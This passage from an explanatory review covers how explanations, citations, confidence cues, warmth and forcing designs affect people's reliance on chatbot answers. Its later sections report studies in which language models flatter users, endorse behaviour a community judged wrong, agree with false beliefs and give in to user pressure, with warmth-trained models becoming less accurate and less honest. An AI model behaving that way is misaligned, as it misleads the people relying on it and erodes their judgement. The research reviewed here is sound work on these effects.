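| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

All the discrimination scores are low because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but not significantly. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, a significant difference.

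Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% wrote a question. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, only 28% did, the same share as after a right answer with an explanation. With sources alone, 47% wrote a question after a wrong answer and 34% after a right one.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened one on every question that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% when there were none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even they accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, and they spent about twice as long on the question. All the links were real and relevant, and the pages they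 led to were mostly accurate.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes", but its population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences between the questions could account for the gap. But the result resembles that of the maze experiments described earlier, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the error easy to see.

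A designer's choice between showing sources alone and showing sources with an explanation depends on how often the model is right. Adding the explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7. Under the table's assumption, the explanation improves final accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A company whose model is more accurate than that therefore has a reason to show explanations, even though they increase over-reliance.

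### Search results beside the answer

Many of Kim and colleagues' participants never saw what the linked pages contained. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed some participants web content alongside AI answers. The 560 participants rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three contained a small falsehood and three a large one. On swallowed chewing gum, for instance, the true answer was that it passes through the body, the small falsehood was that it often blocks the intestines, and the large one was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third ran a search themselves.

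| | Answer only | Search results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Large falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall rating of the AI | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search widened the gap between ratings of true and false answers, but only people who searched for themselves rated the true answers higher. The results they found were no more relevant or correct than those the other group saw, so searching itself may have made the confirmation more persuasive. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer.

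Both search groups also gave the AI a lower overall rating, although its answers were the same. The display improved people's judgement but worsened their opinion of the product, which is a trade-off in the sense defined earlier. The researchers suggest that the ratings were lower because people noticed more mistakes and had more to read. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would have removed the search results.

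The benefit also depended on the quality of the search, which included a correct answer in about nine in ten sets of results. People still rated the small falsehoods about 3.4 out of 5, on the believable side of the scale.

### How sure the system is

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how likely its answer is to be right. Most chatbots don't show this number, so users have to infer it from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information users lose. Its 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2 and estimated the chance that each was right.

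Confidence is badly calibrated if, for example, people consider a set of answers 90% likely to be right but only 60% of them are. It discriminates badly if right answers get no more confidence than wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so the explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were wrong. People also overestimated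 the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors in a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The experiment varied the length of the explanation and had the model write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when the reply contained only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Discrimination, however, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

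The wording affected people as one would hope, with "I am not sure" lowering their confidence. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own probability, the researchers reanalysed only the ratings for which the two happened to match. Both calibration and discrimination improved, but nobody actually used such a system from start to finish.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most were not experts, and they had only their own knowledge to rely on. Someone who could look it up might gain more from knowing that the model's answer was doubtful.

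Stated confidence is harmful when it is unrelated to accuracy, because it still affects whether people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues added a sentence expressing confidence or uncertainty, such as "I am confident in my reasoning", to some of a model's explanations, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Their 68 participants accepted 96% of answers with a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with an uncertain one.

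Marking doubtful parts of an answer is not reliably better. In the car-buying experiment, red marks on figures that were wrong prompted more follow-up questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Showing uncertainty for the relations within an answer made people open fewer links and run fewer searches. They may have taken the display as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

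### The model's reasoning on the screen

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and chatbots often show users a summary of these steps. The summary looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may be inaccurate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such summaries help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

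The table gives the shares accepted, which follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

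Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the full reasoning told them apart equally well. Those people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, while people who saw the arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Showing arguments for and against is therefore the better choice where accepting an error is especially harmful. But each group had only 25 people, and each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

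Readers find some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. A reader can see a contradiction on the page, but has to know what belongs in the argument to notice that something is missing. A more confident tone led people to catch fewer errors but did not change their stated trust.

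A reader who finds a flaw in the reasoning can't be sure that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained to solve school maths problems with written steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of one model's correct answers came with invalid steps. Sun and colleagues found that people accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. In the example they published, about whether Miami is on the West Coast, the answer was correct in both versions. If that was true of all their questions, people who rejected an answer because of its flawed reasoning rejected a correct one.

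### Evidence for each claim

An ordinary citation covers a sentence or a paragraph, and the reader has to work out which part it supports. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each to claims and evidence in the source papers. It shows which of the AI's claims have no support and what the answer has left out. In the study, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on plans for Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source links for the other.

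Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links to 3.68 with PaperTrail, and usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48. Reliance hardly changed, from 0.73 with ordinary links to 0.75 with PaperTrail. The measure of reliance was how much of the draft survived editing, with 1 meaning that the person changed nothing.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing, including that learning a complicated interface took attention away from the draft. Participants' comments support this. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and some called the system very slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Like the insurance clerk in the earlier example, these participants used text they doubted. But both interfaces came with the same time guidance,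 so time pressure explains the similar amount of editing only if PaperTrail's evidence took longer to use.

Another possibility is that people trusted the AI less but trusted PaperTrail to flag the problems, and could therefore sensibly leave the unflagged text alone. The researchers also suggest that the interface reassured some people and alarmed others, so the average hid both effects. The reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.21, but a sample of 26 is too small to show whether people split into two groups.

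The reliance measure may be the main problem, because it counts changed words regardless of their importance. Someone who finds a false cost estimate in a 300-word draft and corrects the number has used PaperTrail as intended, but would score above 0.99, which counts as almost total reliance. Someone who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false number would score much lower. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the edited drafts. The experiment therefore shows that claim-by-claim evidence lowered trust and did not lead to noticeably more rewriting, but it does not show whether people removed more errors.

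### A real citation that does not support the claim

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The chatbot answers "14 days" and links to a real housing ministry page on deposits. The page mentions 14 days only as the deadline for registering a deposit when a tenancy begins, and it gives no deadline for returning one.

A tenant who only notices the link learns that the chatbot found an official page. One who opens the page and searches for "14" will find the number and may feel sure of the answer, but only someone who reads the whole sentence will see the problem. In terms of the checking rule, the quick look takes little effort but has almost no chance of catching the error, and it may leave the tenant more confident.

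How much the link should reassure the tenant depends on how often wrong answers have links too. If the chatbot gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and puts a link on 98% of the right answers and 96% of the wrong ones, then 784 right answers and 192 wrong ones have links. An answer with a link is therefore right 80.3% of the time (784 ÷ 976), compared with 80% for all answers.

A tenant can judge an answer far better by reading the linked page than by seeing that there is a link. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, every answer has a link, and the linked page supports 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the tenant finds that the page supports the answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 80% to about 95% (720 ÷ 760). If the page doesn't support it, the chance falls to about 33% (80 ÷ 240).

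The invented rates for links are close to real ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models, when asked to cite their sources, did so in 85% to 98% of replies about the news, and that citing was only weakly related to accuracy. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a test of a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a referendum. Expert reviewers found fault with the sources of over a third of the web-search answers they checked, and the quality of an answer did not indicate whether its sources were sound. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel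 that they needed to check them.

The tenant might be more likely to read the page if the chatbot expressed doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, using real links that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. People opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% otherwise. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. But this was a pilot study with six people, and it is much easier to recognise that a page is unrelated than to notice that the "14 days" on the ministry's page is misleading.

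Sohn and colleagues also made half the answers wrong for both kinds of link, so people who rejected answers with unrelated sources probably rejected many correct ones. The tenant's landlord may likewise have 14 days under a law that the page doesn't mention. A citation that fails to support a claim is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The interface could make the mismatch obvious by printing the ministry's sentence about registering deposits beside the chatbot's claim about returning them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a similar approach for claims about data, using citations that opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. They also made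 incorrect claims seem less accurate than showing the program code did, which contains the same analysis but is harder to read.

An explanation, source or statement of confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones when it looks different for a wrong answer than for a right one, and when people have the time and knowledge to notice. The ministry's sentence can help in this way, as can an explanation that visibly contradicts itself. A bare link, a longer explanation or a confident sentence that the chatbot adds to nearly every answer can only reassure people. To act on what they notice, people also need a better source. The tenant, for example, would need a page that states the deadline for returning a deposit.

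## Friendly, agreeable and humanlike systems

A chatbot's manner can also affect whether people accept its answers. Suppose a man has left cooked rice on the kitchen counter overnight. He asks a chatbot whether he can still eat it, and adds that he thinks reheating will make it safe. He is wrong, because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives heating. The chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

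| | Corrects the man | Agrees with the man |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | No. Reheating does not destroy the toxin. | Yes. Reheating makes it safe. |
| Warm tone | It's a shame to waste food, but please throw it out. Reheating does not destroy the toxin. | Great thinking, and good for you for not wasting food! Reheating makes it safe. |

Warmth is friendliness and concern in the wording, and it can accompany either answer. Both replies that agree with the man are sycophantic, including the curt one, because they put agreeing with him ahead of accuracy. All four replies are also conversational, since the man asks in his own words, gets a reply about his own rice, and can ask something else. A food safety website could give him the same correct advice without a conversation.

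Conversational form, warmth and sycophancy work differently, though people often call all three "friendly" or "humanlike". Conversational form can make a program seem more like a knowledgeable person, and warmth can make it seem well-meaning. Neither has to change the answer, but both may make people less inclined to question it. Sycophancy makes the answer worse, and people may like the system more because they enjoy hearing that they are right.

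### Conversational form

Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* that conversation might mislead people because they reasonably treat eloquence as a sign of knowledge. A person who speaks eloquently about a subject usually knows something about it, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. The paper presents no new data, but its argument fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers could tell very little from models' ordinary explanations about which answers were right.

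In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how conversational form affected 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

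People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to assume this, and so less wary.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four verification conditions. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the information before continuing, some could optionally click such a button, and the rest had no way to verify. Only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. The icon did not reduce trust, as the checking rule would lead us to expect of a general warning.

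People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, so the optional button may have had less effect than it seems. A more serious limitation is that the assistant was always wrong, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the buttons would also have made people doubt true answers.

Some people say they would accept errors in exchange for a humanlike system. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google for finding information "even if it sometimes provides incorrect or misleading information". The question offered three reasons for the preference: ChatGPT is easier to use, feels more humanlike, or is conversational. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

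The 113 people who used both services every day averaged about 3.5 for each reason, indicating slight agreement. The 60 who used only Google every day averaged 2.4 for ease of use and 2.7 for each of the other two reasons. This second group therefore considered humanlike conversation a somewhat better reason to accept errors than ease of use.

These answers measure stated willingness, and the question makes them hard to interpret. People who prefer Google would disagree whatever they thought about errors, and those who agreed may have been picturing anything from one mistake in a thousand answers to one in five. Participants in the maze experiment had to spend credits on explanations, but survey respondents did not have to give anything up for accuracy. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people who use both services may check ChatGPT's answers on Google, in which case they are giving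 up less accuracy than their replies imply.

### Warm wording with the same answer

To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers have to change a chatbot's tone without changing the content of its answers. Yazan and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, randomly assigning 199 people, who had a Google search button beside the chatbot's answers, to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. To produce the warm answers, they had the model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional language, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of further help at the end.

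People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057, compared with .030 for wrong answers).

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. Their results support this, but warmth had such similar effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers that it probably made people more willing to accept any answer, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate, either overall or on the questions it got wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

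The comparison was also between a fairly warm chatbot and a very warm one. People rated the warmth of the neutral version at 4.78 out of 7 and that of the warm version at 5.66. Because the warm version praised every question, part of its effect may have come from flattery.

A tone that makes people more willing to accept any answer does some good when most of the answers are right. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has found a lump and is terrified. If the reply correctly lists the possible causes and tells her to see a doctor but ignores her fear, she may close the window and put off the appointment. That would be under-reliance, and it could do more harm than many cases of over-reliance. A kinder reply with the same advice might persuade her to go.

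This benefit is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than you might expect. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) found that conversations with ChatGPT about flu vaccination were associated with fewer misconceptions and more support for the vaccine. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged people's concerns, but it also cited expert agreement and official agencies and encouraged people to cross-check its answers, so we can't tell how much the empathy contributed.

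### Agreement with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how chatbots agree with users who ask for personal advice, a common use of chatbots. They first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One of the models was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had once withdrawn an update to it because the update was too sycophantic.

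Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did.

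The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In all four conflicts, the community had judged the person in the participant's role to be at fault. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

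| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The first two experiments also asked people to write to the other person in the conflict. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

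People nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first experiment and the live chats, they were 13% more willing to return to the AI with similar questions. They also trusted its ability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

The first experiment varied tone as well as agreement, so some people got approving replies in a warm, humanlike style and others got them in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement had the same effect in either style. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound more businesslike would therefore be unlikely to protect its users. In the second experiment, telling people that an AI had written a reply made them trust it less, but the reply influenced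 them just as much.

All these effects are differences between approving and disapproving replies. The researchers had no neutral baseline, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much approval strengthened people's views and how much disapproval weakened them, or whether people trusted the critical replies less just because they disliked criticism. In the live chats, no outside judge had decided who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, and people often don't act on an intention to apologise.

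### Training a model to be warmer

Cheng and colleagues controlled the replies, so they could combine any tone with any verdict. A company that trains a model to be warm has less control, because the model may learn other habits along with the tone. People often show warmth by softening bad news or avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to agree when it shouldn't.

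Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations with people in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on the rewritten replies and compared the warm model with the original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

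The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on all four tests, with error rates higher by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). In some versions of the questions, the researchers added a remark expressing the user's feelings or a mistaken belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

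| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase of 10 to 30 points, and these averages are below that range or near the bottom of it. The pattern is still worrying, because sad users are among those most likely to want a warm reply, and the warm models lost the most accuracy with them.

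The table also shows that sycophancy can't explain all of the additional errors. When the user expressed a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', but about two-thirds of that gap was there even when the user expressed no belief. Something in the training made the models worse at answering plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but accounting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the extra errors.

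Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned the three largest models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Because training on cold replies did little or no damage, they concluded that warmth was probably responsible for the warm models' loss of accuracy. Instructing the same three models to be warm, with no further training, also tended to lower accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

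### Whether warmth has to reduce accuracy

The reply that kindly told the man to throw out his rice was warm and accurate, so a single answer can be both. It is less clear whether a company can train a model to answer that way reliably.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim and colleagues blamed the wrong cause. Cold replies are not a neutral comparison, because training on them may teach a model to be direct, which could offset damage from the fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source, using either warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies or, as the missing control, the original replies.

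Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Both teams tested general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. In Shi and colleagues' results, average accuracy across these tests and the three models fell by 6.3 percentage points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. They attribute the drop to differences between the training conversations and the tests. A model trained on long, rambling chats may get worse at answering short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats.

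The two sets of results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, while at least two of Shi and colleagues' three models were small. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose knowledge during almost any fine-tuning, as the small Llama model apparently did in the earlier study, while larger ones may keep their knowledge and still become too agreeable. Training larger models on the original replies would help settle the question, but neither team reports doing so.

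Shi and colleagues also tried better training data. They collected 4,803 examples that matched the skills in their tests and wrote two sets of replies. Every reply in the first set was warm. In the second, the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

With these examples, even the models trained on uniformly warm replies changed by only 0, −2 and 0 points in accuracy on common falsehoods. The examples resembled the test questions, so practice may account for some of the improvement over the earlier training. But the result still shows that a model can become warmer without losing much accuracy on factual questions.

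Uniformly warm training did, however, make the three models less honest under pressure. It lowered their scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. The models trained to match their tone to the task scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones, although two of them still did worse than before training. Warmth in every reply therefore seems to reduce honesty even with better data, and developers can limit the loss by using warmth only where it helps.

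The model's tendency to agree with users was harder to change than its tone. On a test in which the user's stated views pointed to one of the answers, the Llama model resisted the user 3.7% of the time before training and still only 9.6% of the time after training with task-matched tones.

The effect of instructing a model to be warm varied widely by model and task. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout cut its score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm only about emotional matters gave the best score of any instruction Shi and colleagues tried. Telling Llama to be warm throughout halved its score on medical reasoning but raised its score on mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long instruction also prompted it to reason more carefully.

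Most of these models were old or small by late 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in longer conversations. They scored sycophancy separately from what they call calibrated validation, in which the model acknowledges the user's feelings without exaggerating them or taking over the user's decisions. Many earlier tests had counted any acknowledgement of feelings against the model.

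In one illustration, a team leader is angry about a colleague's missed deadline, believes the delay was deliberate and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the anger but points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team leader merely insists, the model should keep its answer. If the team leader produces a message in which the colleague admits to the delay, the model should revise its answer. A model that refused to do so would also fail the sycophancy test.

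The benchmark has 500 scenarios of this kind. An AI model plays the user for five messages, adapting its pressure to each reply, and another AI model scores the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the tested models tended to give in to the user as a conversation went on. When told to put accuracy first, the models overcorrected and became cold or dismissive.

This is a trade-off in current models, but it may look worse in the benchmark than in everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a trial model fail, kept that one, so the scenarios are harder than a typical conversation. No real users took part, so the results don't show whether people would have found the accurate replies cold or ignored their advice. Still, the separate scores reveal a drawback that a test of sycophancy alone would miss. If a model stopped both flattering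 the team leader and acknowledging the anger, such a test would show only an improvement.

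## Adding steps that make users think

A designer can change what people have to do before they accept a chatbot's answer. A tax program might ask users to estimate their refund before it shows the AI's figure, or keep the "submit" button grey for ten seconds. Friction is a step, delay or limit that designers add to slow or redirect the user. A cognitive forcing function is friction at the moment of decision, meant to make the user reason before accepting an answer. The refund estimate is a good example, since someone who expected about £300 will notice a figure of £3,000. The grey button may also give people time to think, but they can wait ten seconds without considering the answer.

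The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause for "diagnostic time-outs" and make themselves rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that many wrong diagnoses come from biased or faulty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. It also cites studies in which interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

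### Fast and slow reasoning

Dual-process theory is the usual explanation for why such interruptions might work. It holds that people reason in two ways. Fast reasoning, or System 1, is automatic and uses shortcuts, such as assuming that a new case is like the last one. Slow reasoning, or System 2, works through the details of the case, but people use it less because it takes more effort. The shortcuts usually work well, and much of an expert's skill consists of good ones.

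Buçinca and colleagues think that people form a general view of how competent an AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly, whereas designers who add explanations tend to assume that people will study each one and spot the faulty ones. If people do rely on a general view, an explanation may reassure them whatever it contains. In that case, a better explanation won't help much until something makes them read it.

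The checking rule gives a different account: people skip a check when it takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments support this account, suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations partly because the explanations did too little to make checking easier. Forcing functions also change how much effort checking takes, so their success doesn't show which account is right. People who have already worked out their own answer have done most of the checking and only need to compare it with the AI's.

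### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers in the United States. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might overlook the rice in a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, and suggest replacing the broccoli.

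Some people worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared four possible replacements. In one version of this design, the AI also stated its confidence whenever it was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation in other ways:

- **Answer on request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
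- **Decide first:** people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. The table combines the two plain designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

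| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted (over-reliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Best ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and people found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI, so many would probably have been right without the AI's suggestion. When the researchers counted the ingredient and its replacement together, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which of clicking, deciding first or waiting works best.

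Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should raise the total by almost 5 points. The total rose by only 1 point, which implies that people with forcing did worse when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with about 72% for people with plain explanations. As in the earlier 100-question example, the design led people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate because the averages are rounded and statistically adjusted.

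If people accepted and rejected suggestions at the same rates however accurate the AI was, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. People using an AI that was right 95% of the time would pick the right ingredient about 65% of the time with forcing and 69% without it. Forcing might still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes were more harmful than people's own.

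### Whether people dislike the designs that work

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, give this claim little support.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
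| Difficulty of the task | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the plain ones. The differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small enough to be due to chance, and the task seemed equally difficult with both. People wanted to use the forcing designs significantly more than they wanted to work without AI.

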